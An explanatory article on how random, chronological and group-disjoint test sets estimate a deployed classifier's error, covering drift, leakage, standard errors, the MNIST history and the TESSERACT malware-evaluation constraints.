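# Random and Chronological Test Sets for Deployed Classifiers

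## Two ways to hold out test data

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. A messaging service might use one as a filter that gives each message a score between 0 and 1 and flags it as harmful if the score is high enough. The developers fit the filter to old messages that human reviewers have labelled harmful or harmless. The service's owner then wants to know how often the filter will be wrong on next month's messages.

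The builders cannot yet test the filter on next month's messages, so they keep some of the old labelled ones out of training and count the filter's mistakes on them. They can hold out a random tenth of the collection or the most recent tenth. If messages change over time, the two choices tend to give different error rates, and either can be a poor guide to the filter's error rate next month.

Builders usually divide their labelled cases into three parts. Training data are the cases to which they fit the model. Validation data are the cases on which they compare versions of the model and adjust its settings. Test data are the cases they hold back until those choices are over, in order to estimate the error of the finished model. The test data can come from several places:

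- A random test set consists of held-out cases drawn at random from the same span of time as the training cases. If the labelled messages run from January to June, it contains messages from all six months, in about the same proportions as the training data.
- A chronological test set consists of held-out cases that all date from after the last training case. The builders might train on January to April and test on May and June. Other names for this are temporal validation and out-of-time validation.
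- An audit sample consists of cases that the owner draws at random from live use after deployment and then has reviewers label. The draw has to cover all the traffic. Messages that users complained about, or that the filter itself flagged, are a selection and give a distorted picture of the rest.

The random test set represents traffic from the same months as the training data, the chronological test set represents traffic from the months just after, and the audit sample represents live traffic at the time of the audit. Next month's traffic is a fourth population, and the results of each test apply to it only to the extent that it resembles the traffic tested.

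### Notation

Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, use a notation that makes these differences exact. Divide time into periods, say months. A case z is an input x (the message) together with its label y (harmful or harmless), and P_t is the distribution of cases in period t, meaning the probability of each kind of case that could turn up in that month. A loss ℓ(f, z) measures how badly a model f does on a case z. The simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. Then

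L_t(f) = the expected value of ℓ(f, z) when z comes from P_t.

With the simple loss, L_t(f) is the filter's error rate in month t. The model f stays fixed, so any change in L_t(f) between months comes from changes in the cases.

Suppose the training data cover months 1 to T, and a share w_t comes from month t. A random test set estimates the weighted average w_1 L_1(f) + … + w_T L_T(f). A chronological test set from the following month estimates L_{T+1}(f), and an audit in any later month t estimates L_t(f). The owner wants to know L_t(f) for a month that has not begun. Han and colleagues describe the usual situation, in which there are few cases from the current period and many from earlier periods, whose distributions may differ a good deal.

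L_t(f) can rise or fall over time. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, on answering questions about news articles and predicting scientific citations. They grouped the scores by the year of the article or paper. Both models did better on later news and worse on later papers.

### Exchangeability

A random split is valid if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Someone who received exchangeable messages without their dates could only guess which came first.

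Thomas and colleagues explain exchangeability in terms of independent draws from a single distribution, which is a stronger condition. Draws are exchangeable if every order of the same results is equally probable. Balls drawn from an urn without replacement meet this definition, even though each draw changes the odds of the next and so the draws aren't independent.

A random split is justified if the labelled messages and next month's messages together form one exchangeable sequence, meaning that swapping any two messages leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If the builders train f on some of the labelled messages, f then has the same expected loss on a held-out message as on one from next month. The average loss on the held-out set is therefore an unbiased estimate of next month's error rate.

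When the builders shuffle the collection before dividing it, the held-out messages become exchangeable with the training messages, whatever their dates and without any assumption about the data. Shuffling cannot do the same for messages outside the collection, because whether next month's traffic is exchangeable with last spring's depends on how users and the world change.

### The NIST competition and MNIST

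A well-documented early failure of the assumption came from a difference between groups of people, not a change over time. In 1992 the US Census Bureau and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a competition to test how well machines could read hand-printed characters. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) reports that 26 organisations returned results. NIST had sent them characters written by 2,100 Census field workers, which they could use for training, and then a test set written by 500 high school students.

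LeCun, Jackel and colleagues report in *Learning Algorithms for Classification* that many competitors had measured error rates below 1% on validation sets drawn from the training data, but did much worse on the test. AT&T Bell Laboratories, where LeCun and colleagues worked, entered four systems, and NIST measured their error rates on the test digits at between 3.2% and 4.8%.

NIST then investigated the gap with one classifier of its own, which labels a digit by its resemblance to the training digits. Wilkinson and colleagues trained it on digits written by 450 people from one group, then tested it on digits written by other people in that group and by people in the other group.

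| Training digits by | Error on census workers' digits | Error on students' digits |
|---|---|---|
| Census workers | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Students | 3.5% | 3.8% |

The 1.7% error rate was a sound measure of how the classifier did on digits from other census workers, but it underestimated the error on the students' digits by a factor of four. The classifier trained on the students' digits did about equally well on both groups. Wilkinson and colleagues infer from this that the students' digits covered most of the variety in the census digits and more. For instance, sevens with a crossbar were far more common among the students. When Kodak added crossed sevens to its training data, its error on the test digits fell from 4.7% to 4.1%.

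Handwriting may not explain the whole gap. NIST used different programs to cut the two groups' forms into single characters, and the one for the census forms failed much more often. If it failed mostly on the hard cases, the remaining census digits were easier than the full set the workers wrote. Those workers were also a selected group, since 1,300 of the 3,400 field workers never returned a form.

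LeCun and colleagues responded by dividing the data again. They put the digits of 250 students into a new training set and those of the other 250 into a new test set, then added census digits to bring each set to 60,000. They used only 10,000 of the test digits. The resulting dataset, MNIST, was a standard benchmark in machine learning for decades. They divided the data again partly because their methods adjusted a model's complexity on the assumption that training and test data share a distribution. LeCun gives a more general reason in *MNIST handwritten digit database*: the conclusions of a learning experiment should not depend on which samples are used for training and which for testing.

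Wagstaff (2025) notes in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* that the creators of MNIST took care that no writer had digits in both the training and test sets. Digits by the same writer resemble each other, so one can treat writers, rather than individual digits, as exchangeable. A random split of single digits would have put most writers in both sets, a form of leakage (information that reaches the model in training but would be missing in use). The test set also looks smaller when counted by writer. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) traced the digits to their sources and found that 4,999 of the 10,000 public test digits came from just 48 census workers. They add that these digits are so clean that they contribute little to the total error.

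The new split made MNIST a fair test for comparing learning methods, but not a way to predict accuracy on census forms. Wilkinson and colleagues thought the students' attitude to the task was probably closer to that of the general public filling in a census form. If they were right, the test set that upset the competitors was a better guide to the intended use than the validation sets on which they had scored well. LeCun and colleagues agreed that such a mismatch between training and test data can occur in a real application, and thought it wise to guard against it. NIST's only recommendation to prospective buyers was to test a system on data from their own application, in a realistic setting.

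MNIST also shows why builders keep validation and test data apart. Researchers tuned and compared models on the same 10,000 public test digits for about 25 years. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the 50,000 test digits that MNIST's creators had never distributed, and trained a small neural network that misclassified 0.82% of the public digits and 1.08% of the undistributed ones. The difference is small and close to what chance alone could produce, but most other methods also had higher error rates on the undistributed digits. The ranking of the classifiers changed less than their error rates did.

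### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on. Drift is distribution shift that develops over time, and it comes in three kinds, depending on which part of P_t changes.

In a shift of inputs, the mix of incoming messages, P_t(x), changes, but the probability that a given message has a particular label, P_t(y | x), stays the same. If the service opens in Brazil, for example, a third of its messages might suddenly be in Portuguese. The crossed seven is another example, since its shape is unfamiliar but it is still a seven.

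A base-rate shift changes P_t(y), the share of positive cases (here, harmful messages), but leaves P_t(x | y) unchanged. For example, a gang of fraudsters might give up, so that harmful messages fall from 1% of traffic to 0.2%, while the remaining ones look the same as before.

Concept shift changes which label goes with a given input, so P_t(y | x) changes. If the service bans gambling advertisements on 1 June, the same advertisement is harmless in May and harmful in June. A change in base rate can also change P_t(y | x) for ambiguous messages, because a remark that might be a threat or a joke is more likely to be a joke when threats are rare. But the term concept shift is best kept for changes in the labelling rule or in what the messages mean.

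Real shifts usually combine several kinds of change. Wagstaff tested classifiers trained on MNIST on 10,000 five-digit ZIP Codes, each assembled from NIST digits in one person's handwriting. A support vector machine that misread 2.07% of MNIST test digits misread 7.0% of the codes. If its errors had been independent and equally frequent on the new digits, it would have misread 1 − (1 − 0.0207)^5, or 9.9%, of the codes.

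Wagstaff attributes this at least partly to a different mix of digits, which would be a base-rate shift. Eights and nines are rare in ZIP Codes, and the classifier makes more mistakes on some digits than others. But the writers also changed. Students wrote half of the MNIST test digits, while by Wagstaff's counts only about one in seven of the ZIP Code writers were students, so the ZIP Code handwriting was probably cleaner. Mistakes may also cluster in some people's digits, which would leave more codes with no mistakes. We can't separate these causes using the 7.0% alone, but it shows that a shift can make a classifier's task easier.

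### Measures of error

The plain error rate counts a missed threat and a wrongly flagged joke as equal mistakes, but a filter's owner rarely considers them equal. Two other rates measure them separately. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the filter flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful messages that it misses. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the filter flags a message. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but usually raises the false negative rate. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, and it depends on the base rate as well as on the filter.

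If a filter with a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1% checks 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful, it catches 900 harmful messages and flags 990 harmless ones, so its precision is 48%. It makes 1,090 mistakes, more than the 1,000 made by a filter that never flags anything. If the base rate falls to 0.2% and the two error rates stay the same, the filter catches 180 harmful messages and flags 998 harmless ones. Precision drops to 15%, although the overall error rate falls only from 1.09% to 1.02%.

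Two further measures use the scores directly and need no threshold. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a random harmful message scores higher than a random harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0.5 for random guessing. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the messages that score about 0.8, for example, about 80% should be harmful. A filter can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Halving every score of a well-calibrated filter preserves the order of the messages, and therefore the AUC, but makes the filter poorly calibrated, because about 80% of the messages that now score about 0.4 are harmful.

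## What a random test set measures

Suppose the messaging service has 20,000 labelled messages from January to June. Its builders train the filter on 18,000 of them and hold out a random 2,000. A held-out message comes from month t with probability w_t, and its expected loss is then L_t(f), provided it is independent of the training data. The average loss on the 2,000 messages is therefore an unbiased estimate of the weighted average

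w_1 L_1(f) + … + w_6 L_6(f),

which means that over many repetitions of the draw, the estimates would average out to this value.

Suppose each month from January to June supplies a sixth of the messages, and the filter's error rate is 4% from January to May and 10% in June. A random test set would give an error rate of about 5%, and the result would be the same if the 10% month were January instead of June. Each month's weight also depends on how many of its messages were labeled, so if reviewers labeled twice as many messages in June as in each other month, June's error rate would count twice as much as any other month's.

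The independence condition is needed because a model fits its own training cases too closely. The error on those cases, which *Supervised Classification* (2017) calls the apparent error, is usually too low. The error on a held-out case can be too low for the same reason if the training data contain a copy of it or a closely related case.

### The standard error

Another draw of 2,000 messages would give a slightly different error rate. When each answer is either right or wrong, the standard error of an error rate p measured on n independent cases is √(p(1 − p)/n), as Miller explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). For an error rate of 5% on 2,000 messages, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 2,000) = 0.0049, or about half a percentage point. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate, from about 4% to 6%. Halving the width of the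 interval requires four times as many messages.

The false negative rate is much harder to measure, because only harmful messages count towards it. If 1% of messages are harmful, the test set contains about 20 of them. A filter that misses two has a measured false negative rate of 10% with a standard error of 6.7 points, and the standard error formula is unreliable with so few cases. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 900 harmful messages, or about 90,000 messages drawn at random.

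The formula also fails when cases come in related groups. Miller corrects it by adding a term for pairs of cases in the same group:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄).

Here SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, s_i is the score on case i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different cases that share a group. If the filter tends to get whole groups right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the interval widens. On DROP, a reading test for language models with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction tripled the standard error, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, the correction raised the standard error by just 10%.

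Builders can get more out of the same data by cross-validation, in which they divide the collection into, say, five parts and train five times, each time testing on the part left out. Every case is then tested once, but the five models share most of their training data, which makes the error bar hard to compute. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, computed the usual 95% interval on about 1,800 data sets and compared it with the AUC on a separate half of each. The interval contained that AUC only 55% of the time. Even a correct interval would have contained it only about 83% of the time, because the separate half has sampling error of its own, but the usual interval is still clearly too narrow. Intervals from a single held-out set did better in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024), where they were very reliable but considerably wider.

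### Dates in a random split

The interval, however narrow it is, estimates only the average error rate over January to June. That average does not include the July error rate, L_7(f), so the random test would give the same result whether the filter did well or badly in July.

The random test is easier than real use because of the dates of the training messages. On average, half of them are later than a given test message. With 18,000 training messages in six months, there is one about every 15 minutes, so for a test message from the middle of March, the filter can interpolate between training messages sent shortly before and after it. In July the filter has to extrapolate from older messages, and by the end of the month the newest of these is a month old.

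Suppose a new parcel scam started on 10 May. A random split puts about nine tenths of the scam messages into the training data, and the test measures how well the filter recognises the rest. A filter in use on 10 May would have had no examples of the scam to learn from. The July filter will also have no examples of the next scam when it starts, and the resulting loss of accuracy varies a good deal between applications.

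### Duplicates and near-duplicates

Leakage can make the score too good even as an estimate for January to June. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) collected reports of errors affecting 329 papers in 17 scientific fields and found data leakage in every field. According to Roth, their count had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by mid-2024.

The simplest kind of leakage between training and test sets comes from duplicates. If a spammer sends one message to a thousand people, a random split puts some copies in the training set and others in the test set, and the filter can classify the test copies correctly by memorizing the training ones. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) examines six data sets of malicious programs rendered as images. Removing near-duplicates lowered accuracy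 by 5.3 to 10.5 points on the four data sets with substantial leakage, but did not measurably lower it on the other two.

Removing duplicates also shrinks the training set, which could lower accuracy by itself. To check this, the researchers kept the deduplicated test set fixed and removed every near-duplicate of a test picture from the training pool. They then trained either on one picture from each remaining group of near-duplicates or on random pictures, duplicates included. The extra duplicates did not restore the accuracy, so the drop came from test pictures no longer having copies in the training set.

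The effect of this leakage grows with the number of copies and with the model's capacity to memorise. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) added 20%, 40% and so on up to 100% of the test set to the training data of a language model for code, and the model's score rose almost linearly. Roth copied test cases into the training data of six kinds of model. The effect was weakest for naive Bayes, a simple model that can't fit individual cases. At duplication rates of 10% and 30%, it was strongest for unrestricted decision trees, which can fit every case exactly.

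Exact copies are easy to find by computing a short fingerprint, or hash, of every case and looking for matches. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a public archive of time series, uses this method. Finding near-duplicates requires a measure of similarity and a threshold above which two cases count as too similar.

### Features computed with later data

A feature can also contain information from after the prediction. For example, each message's record might include the number of complaints about it. Complaints build up over several days, so old messages have their full counts, but a new message has none when the filter scores it. The filter would do very well on the random test, and equally well on a chronological test made from the same records. Splitting the data differently can't remove this leak, because the fault is in the records themselves. The builders have to check when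 each feature's value became known.

Shafin and Ahmed (2026), in *Leakage-Safe and Scheduler-Aware Machine Learning for Grid Job Runtime Prediction*, used records of computing jobs on a French grid to predict a job's running time before it started. They kept the submission time, the resources requested, and the identities of the user and the program. They excluded the waiting time, the processor time and memory used, the final status, and the last site where the job ran.

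Averages over past cases need the same care. When Shafin and Ahmed predicted a job's running time from the user's earlier jobs, they used only jobs submitted before it. Even this rule may leak a little future information, because an earlier job can still be running, with its total running time unknown, when the new one arrives.

Some leaks hardly change the test score. *REFORMS* (2023), a reporting standard for science that uses machine learning, counts it as leakage to normalise training and test data together, for instance by subtracting an average computed over both. When Roth did this on 2,047 data sets, the average change in AUC was 0.000. When he replaced each category with its share of positive cases, also computed over both training and test data, the AUC rose by 0.021 on average, because the shares contain the test labels. All these data sets are tables, so the results may not carry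 over to text or images.

### Shared events and users

Cases can be related without being copies. If one fraudster writes forty different messages from the same account, a random split puts some in both the training and test sets, and the filter can learn to recognise the account instead of the fraud. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compares classifiers that judge whether a language model's answer is harmful, using data in which 16 models answered every question. With a random split, a classifier could have learned which questions tend to draw harmful answers, so the researchers kept all answers to a question on the same side of the split.

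In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) measured how much such relationships can inflate a score. He followed 32.5 million lines of code in 120 software projects and tried to predict which lines would disappear. An early version of his classifier, which predicted whether a line would be gone within ninety days, reached an AUC of 0.92. He did not believe the result because nothing in his other analyses could explain such a high score.

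The corrected study counts a line as removed if it disappears with its whole file or in an edit that deletes more than twenty lines of the file. It counts smaller edits as local revisions. The model had up to 196 features describing the line, its file, its author and the commit that added it (a commit is a set of changes that a programmer saves together). All the features were known when the line was written. Gurov measured concordance, the share of pairs of lines whose lifetimes the model ranks in the right order. Like the AUC, concordance is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

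He then split the lines written in one half-year between training and test sets in several ways. For comparison, he also trained the model on lines written earlier and tested it on lines from that half-year.

| How the lines were separated | Concordance for removal |
|---|---|
| By file | 0.83 |
| By removal event | 0.77 |
| By commit or by directory | about 0.75 |
| Training on earlier lines only | 0.72 |

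A split by file keeps lines from the same file together, but it can separate lines from the same commit, since one commit often adds lines to many files. Those lines share a context and tend to have the same outcome. Of the lines from one commit that later disappeared, two thirds disappeared together. Keeping each commit on one side of the split removed about 0.08 of the 0.11 difference between the file split and the chronological test, even though the commit split still mixed dates. Most of the difference therefore came from shared commits, not from training on later lines.

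The remaining 0.03 is a poor measure of the effect of time, because the forward test also used different training data. Concordance on the forward test ranged from 0.55 to 0.72 over five test periods, and the table shows the model's best period. Comparing only lines from the same project did not remove the leak, since concordance was still higher on the file split (0.71) than on the forward test (0.61). For local revision, which depends less on mass deletions, the forward test result was only about 0.06 below the file split result.

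### The greenhouse readings

A second example comes from crop diseases. *Environmental sensor readings in two crop disease image datasets identify the session* (Kang, 2026) examines a Korean data set of 5,767 photographs of greenhouse crops. Each photograph comes with a series of sensor readings from the greenhouse, and the task is to assign it to one of 25 classes, which combine crop, disease and severity. Earlier researchers had reported that adding the sensor readings improved an image classifier. Kang suspected that the readings identified the photo session (one greenhouse on one day), and that a classifier could infer the disease from the session.

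The data set contains only 780 different series of readings, so most photographs share theirs with others. Of the shared series, 98.6% occur on only one date and 98.4% with only one disease. Kang trained one classifier on the sensor readings alone and another on only the date and time of the photograph. He tested each classifier on a random split and on a split that kept all photographs with the same series together in either the training set or the test set, drawing each kind of split seven times.

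| Information used | Macro-F1, random split | Macro-F1, split by series |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | 0.885 | 0.653 |
| Date and time | 0.899 | 0.595 |
| None (always the commonest class) | 0.014 | 0.015 |

F1 combines precision with the share of a class's cases that the classifier finds, and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the classes. On the random split, 95.9% of test photographs had readings that also occurred in training. When Kang removed this overlap, macro-F1 from sensor readings fell by 0.23, and the intervals for the two splits, 0.873 to 0.896 and 0.587 to 0.720, are far apart. On the random split, a classifier given only the date and time did about as well as the one given sensor readings, which fits Kang's suspicion.

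The 0.653 probably still overstates how much the readings reveal about plants. Each photo date has about twelve series, so when one series is held out, others from the same day usually remain in the training set. Kang could not hold out whole days and keep all 25 classes, because four of them were each photographed on only one date.

He also reanalysed one of the earlier studies, which reported a macro-F1 of 0.904 for a model that combined photographs with sensor readings. On that study's own split, the date and time alone gave 0.910. In addition, 31.5% of the test photographs were also in the training set. The sensor readings might still help a little, but the published score can't show that they do.

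### Splitting by group

Gurov's split by commit and Kang's split by series are group-disjoint splits, which randomly assign whole groups of cases, rather than single cases, to training or test. The dates stay mixed, so the training data still contain cases from after the test cases. Such a split estimates the average error over the same months as before, but for cases from new commits, users or sessions. It prevents a model from benefiting from training cases related to the test cases, but it doesn't account for changes over time that affect all groups.

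Builders can split a dataset by group only if they know which group each example belongs to. Phishing websites often come from ready-made kits, but builders usually can't tell from a page which kit produced it. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a collection of phishing pages, therefore dropped every test page that was too similar to a training page.

A strict split can also remove too much from the training data. Kang held out whole farms in a second data set, which covered fruit crops on 24 farms, and an image classifier's macro-F1 fell from 0.823 on a random split to 0.323. Only 35% of the test images from the held-out farms showed a combination of crop, plant part and disease that also occurred in training, so the drop partly measures how the classifier handles combinations it was never trained on.

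The right grouping depends on the intended use. Shafin and Ahmed's best model for predicting running times had an R² (the share of the variation that the predictions account for) of 0.70 on a random split, but only 0.13 when all the test users were new and 0.21 when all the test programs were new. If most of next month's jobs come from returning users, 0.13 is too low an estimate. Kapoor and Narayanan count related cases in the training and test sets as leakage unless the claim is about data with the same relationships. The messaging service could measure the error separately for new and returning users and weight the two results by each group's share of live traffic.

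### Uses of the random test

A random test set can draw on the whole collection, so it is more precise for the same amount of labelling. This matters most for rare subgroups. Suppose the service receives 15 threats in Portuguese a month. In a test on June alone, a measured false negative rate of 10% would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Cross-validation over all six months can test the filter on 90 threats, which reduces the standard error to about 3 points if the threats are unrelated. A single random tenth of the data would contain only about nine, so the advantage depends on using the same data for both training and testing in different rounds.

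The random test is also good for finding coding errors, because training and test messages come from the same months and drift can't explain a bad result. If the filter does no better than guessing, the builders should look for a fault such as labels attached to the wrong messages. They should also look for a fault if the result is suspiciously good, as Gurov's 0.92 was.

Finally, the random test provides a reference level for measuring later decay. Suppose the filter had an error rate of 5% on 2,000 random test messages, and an audit of 2,000 live messages in September finds 8%. The increase is 3 points with a standard error of 0.8, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But if leakage had lowered the first figure from a true 7%, two of the three points would come from leakage and only one from any change since June. The reference should therefore come from a split that keeps related messages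 together. It also applies only to the model the builders tested. If they retrain the filter on all 20,000 messages before release, as many do, the 5% was measured on a slightly different filter from the one they release.

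## What a chronological test set measures

Suppose the builders train the filter on January to April and test it on May and June, with half the test messages from each month. The average loss then estimates

½ L_5(f) + ½ L_6(f),

where f is the filter trained up to the end of April. The parcel scam that started on 10 May now counts as it would in use, because the training data contain no examples of it.

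The estimate holds for this filter in May and June, when its newest training message is at most two months old. To apply it to July, the builders must assume that the filter they use then will have training data about as recent, and that July will differ from the training months about as much as May and June did.

### Conditions for a clean test

The test simulates a filter that the builders finished on 30 April, so everything that went into the filter must have existed by that day. Keeping later messages out of the training data is easier than keeping later information out of the rest of the filter.

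The service may have recorded when someone sent each message, when a recipient complained about it and when a reviewer labelled it. The builders should split the messages by the date on which the filter would have scored them. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared several dates that malware researchers use for Android apps. Attackers can easily change the modification date inside an app's file, and newer development kits remove it by default. Many researchers use the day someone first submitted the app to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. Even after allowing for a lag, these submission dates matched Google Play publication dates little better than random later dates did, and no better for malware in 2023.

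Features need a cutoff too. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), a study of predicting students' results from online course logs, describes a way to enforce one. The software deletes records later than the cutoff from every source before it joins or averages anything. It then stores the latest date in the data used for each group of features, and stops if that date is after the cutoff. For a test message, the cutoff is the moment of scoring, so the features for a message sent on 20 May can include the sender's complaint count up to that date, as they would in live use.

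The builders must use only the training months to choose the threshold and to compute anything that depends on the data as a whole, such as averages for scaling, word lists and calibration. If they choose the threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate in May and June, they are testing a filter they couldn't have built on 30 April. *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection* (Ozbek, El-Khatib and Yang, 2026) tests attack detectors for industrial plants, and uses only earlier data for preprocessing, fitting, calibration and setting thresholds. The rule also applies to cut-offs that define the labels. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) defines an extreme level of security alerts by the 95th percentile of the training data, and keeps that number fixed during the test.

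Labels are harder to place in time because many depend on events after the case. Suppose a message counts as harmful if its recipient reports it within 14 days. The label of a message sent on 25 April is final only on 9 May, so a filter trained on it has used information from the test period. Li (2026) states in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* that when outcomes take a time H to settle, a case from time s may enter the training data for a test starting at time t only if s + H ≤ t. The builders therefore have to leave at least 14 days between the last training message and the first test message.

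When outcomes overlap, neighbouring cases share part of their labels, so a model can score well even on pure noise. Li tested this with five-fold cross-validation. When he shuffled the cases, the correlation between predictions and outcomes was 0.32. When he made each fold one unbroken stretch of time, it was 0.004, although the models trained on just as much later data. The inflated score came from later cases that were close to the test cases, and the amount of later data mattered little.

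Some researchers also widen the gap to cover the period that features look back over. *MarathonTS* (2026), a benchmark of hourly time series, leaves out 168 hours because both its longest outcome and its longest feature cover a week. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026), which covers financial markets, needs about 87 trading days: 60 for the features, 20 for the outcome and 7 to confirm that an episode has begun. It leaves out 140 to be safe. However, with a gap of 140 trading days, more than half a year, the test measures only models that are already at least that old, and an owner who retrains every month will never use a model that old.

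### Pretrained language models

Many filters start from a language model that another company trained on web text. If that text runs to December, it may include warnings about the parcel scam, even though the builders' own training messages stop in April. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* that a test on past data therefore needs two cutoffs, one for the inputs to each prediction and one for the data used to train the model.

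A developer's stated cutoff isn't always reliable. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model with a stated cutoff of 1930 that correctly identified the US president in 1936. Franklin Roosevelt took office in 1933, so the training data evidently included later text. Some researchers train models from scratch to be sure of the cutoff. *NoLBERT* (2025) is a text model trained only on documents from 1976 to 1995, and *DatedGPT* (2026) is a family of twelve small language models, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. In a financial forecasting exercise with the DatedGPT models, the setup that allowed later knowledge earned 26.4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more per standard deviation than the one that excluded it.

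Chen and colleagues found the opposite effect in models that forecast share returns from past returns. They compared versions of each model with different training cutoff years, giving each version the same inputs. In 18 of 20 comparisons for the United States, versions trained on one to three more years, including the forecast period, had larger errors than the version whose training data ended before that period. With training data from markets around the world, the median effect was slightly favourable. Because the versions were trained independently, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the added years, but it does show that training on data from after the cutoff doesn't always raise the score.

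Share returns are noisy, and a model can learn little about one month from the years around it. A scam filter built on a language model may gain more, since a web page in the language model's training data can quote a test message word for word. The simplest way to avoid this is to test only on messages sent after the language model's training cutoff, but with a recent model that may leave only a month or two of test data.

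### The TESSERACT constraints

Research on malicious software has produced the best-known rules for chronological tests. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and proposed three constraints:

- C1: every training app is older than every test app.
- C2: in each period of the test, the malicious and the harmless apps come from the same dates.
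- C3: the share of malicious apps in the test data is close to the share in real use, which they put at about 10% for Android.

C2 guards against a classifier that sorts apps by age instead of by whether they are harmful. If all the harmless apps are newer, the classifier can recognise them by their use of functions that Android added recently.

C3 matters because precision and F1 both depend on the base rate. One of the classifiers, MaMaDroid, had a published F1 of up to 0.99 on a test in which 86% of the apps were malicious. Pendlebury and colleagues trained it on 2014 data with 90% malware and tested it on apps from the next two years. Its F1 was 0.96 when 90% of the test apps were malicious and 0.30 when 10% were. The 0.96 is only slightly better than the 0.95 that a program would score on the same test by flagging every app.

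They also compared ways of ordering the data, with malware making up 10% of both the training and test sets. The second classifier, Drebin, is a simpler model that uses features such as the permissions an app requests.

| Order of the data | F1, Drebin | F1, MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation, dates mixed | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Testing on apps from the past | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
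| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Old malware is easier to recognise than new malware because variants of the old families are still in the training data. The fall from 0.91 to 0.58 reflects both change over time and a difference in training data, since the classifier trained on nine tenths of three years of apps in cross-validation but on only one year of apps in the forward test.

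Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, with 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. This time Drebin scored 0.30 when the malicious and harmless apps came from different periods, and 0.47 in the forward test that met all three constraints. Violating C2 can therefore lower a score as well as raise it.

### Area under time

A forward test over two years hides a good deal in a single F1. Pendlebury and colleagues calculate the score for each month and then summarise the curve by its area under time, or AUT:

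AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(x_k) + f(x_{k+1})]/2.

In this formula, f(x_k) is the score in test month k, such as F1, N is the number of test months, and the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. The AUT is the average of the monthly scores, with the first and last months given half weight. For example, monthly scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 give an AUT of (0.75 + 0.60)/2 = 0.675.

Over 24 months, Drebin had an AUT of 0.58, MaMaDroid 0.32 and a neural network 0.64. Anyone comparing the published scores would have chosen MaMaDroid. In cross-validation on the new data, Drebin and the neural network scored about the same.

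Every full month has the same weight in the AUT, however few cases it contains. Pendlebury and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 apps per period. But if 10% of those are malware, the period has only 100 malicious apps. If the classifier finds half of them, the standard error of that share is 5 percentage points. Chow and colleagues noticed that one widely used data set has 75 apps for December 2016. Leaving out that month raised one classifier's average yearly AUT from 0.46 to 0.49.

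The AUT also depends on the length of the test. Kan and colleagues followed Drebin and a neural network using the same features for four years. Over the first 24 months, the network's AUT was 0.64 and Drebin's was 0.61. Over all 48 months, the two scored 0.49 and 0.50, and the network no longer had the advantage that Pendlebury and colleagues had found. An AUT is hard to interpret without the number of months it covers, and AUTs over different lengths are not comparable.

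### The same decay, four different error rates

A test with a clean split can still predict a filter's error in use poorly. Suppose a filter's error rate is 5% in the months it was trained on and rises by one percentage point each month after that. Refitting the filter on newer messages brings the error back to 5%, and it then rises at the same pace. The service has twelve months of labelled messages.

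| Test or use of the filter | Months since the last training month | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Random test | 0 | 5% |
| Train on months 1–9, test on months 10–12 | 1, 2 and 3 | 7% |
| Refit on all 12 months, then use for six months | 1 to 6 | 8.5% |
| Refit every month | 1 | 6% |

The chronological test gives an error of 7%, the average of 6%, 7% and 8%. If the builders refit the filter on all twelve months and then leave it alone for half a year, its error climbs from 6% to 11% and averages 8.5%, so the test's estimate is 1.5 points too low. If they retrain the filter every month, the estimate is one point too high. The random test's estimate is too low in both cases, but with monthly retraining it is off by only one point, the same amount as the chronological test's.

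The mismatch arises because the test and the intended use cover different periods after the training data. Builders who plan to use the filter unchanged for six months could train on months 1 to 6 and test on months 7 to 12, which gives an error rate of 8.5% under these assumptions. A filter trained on half the data would probably be somewhat worse from the start, so the measured error rate would be a little too high.

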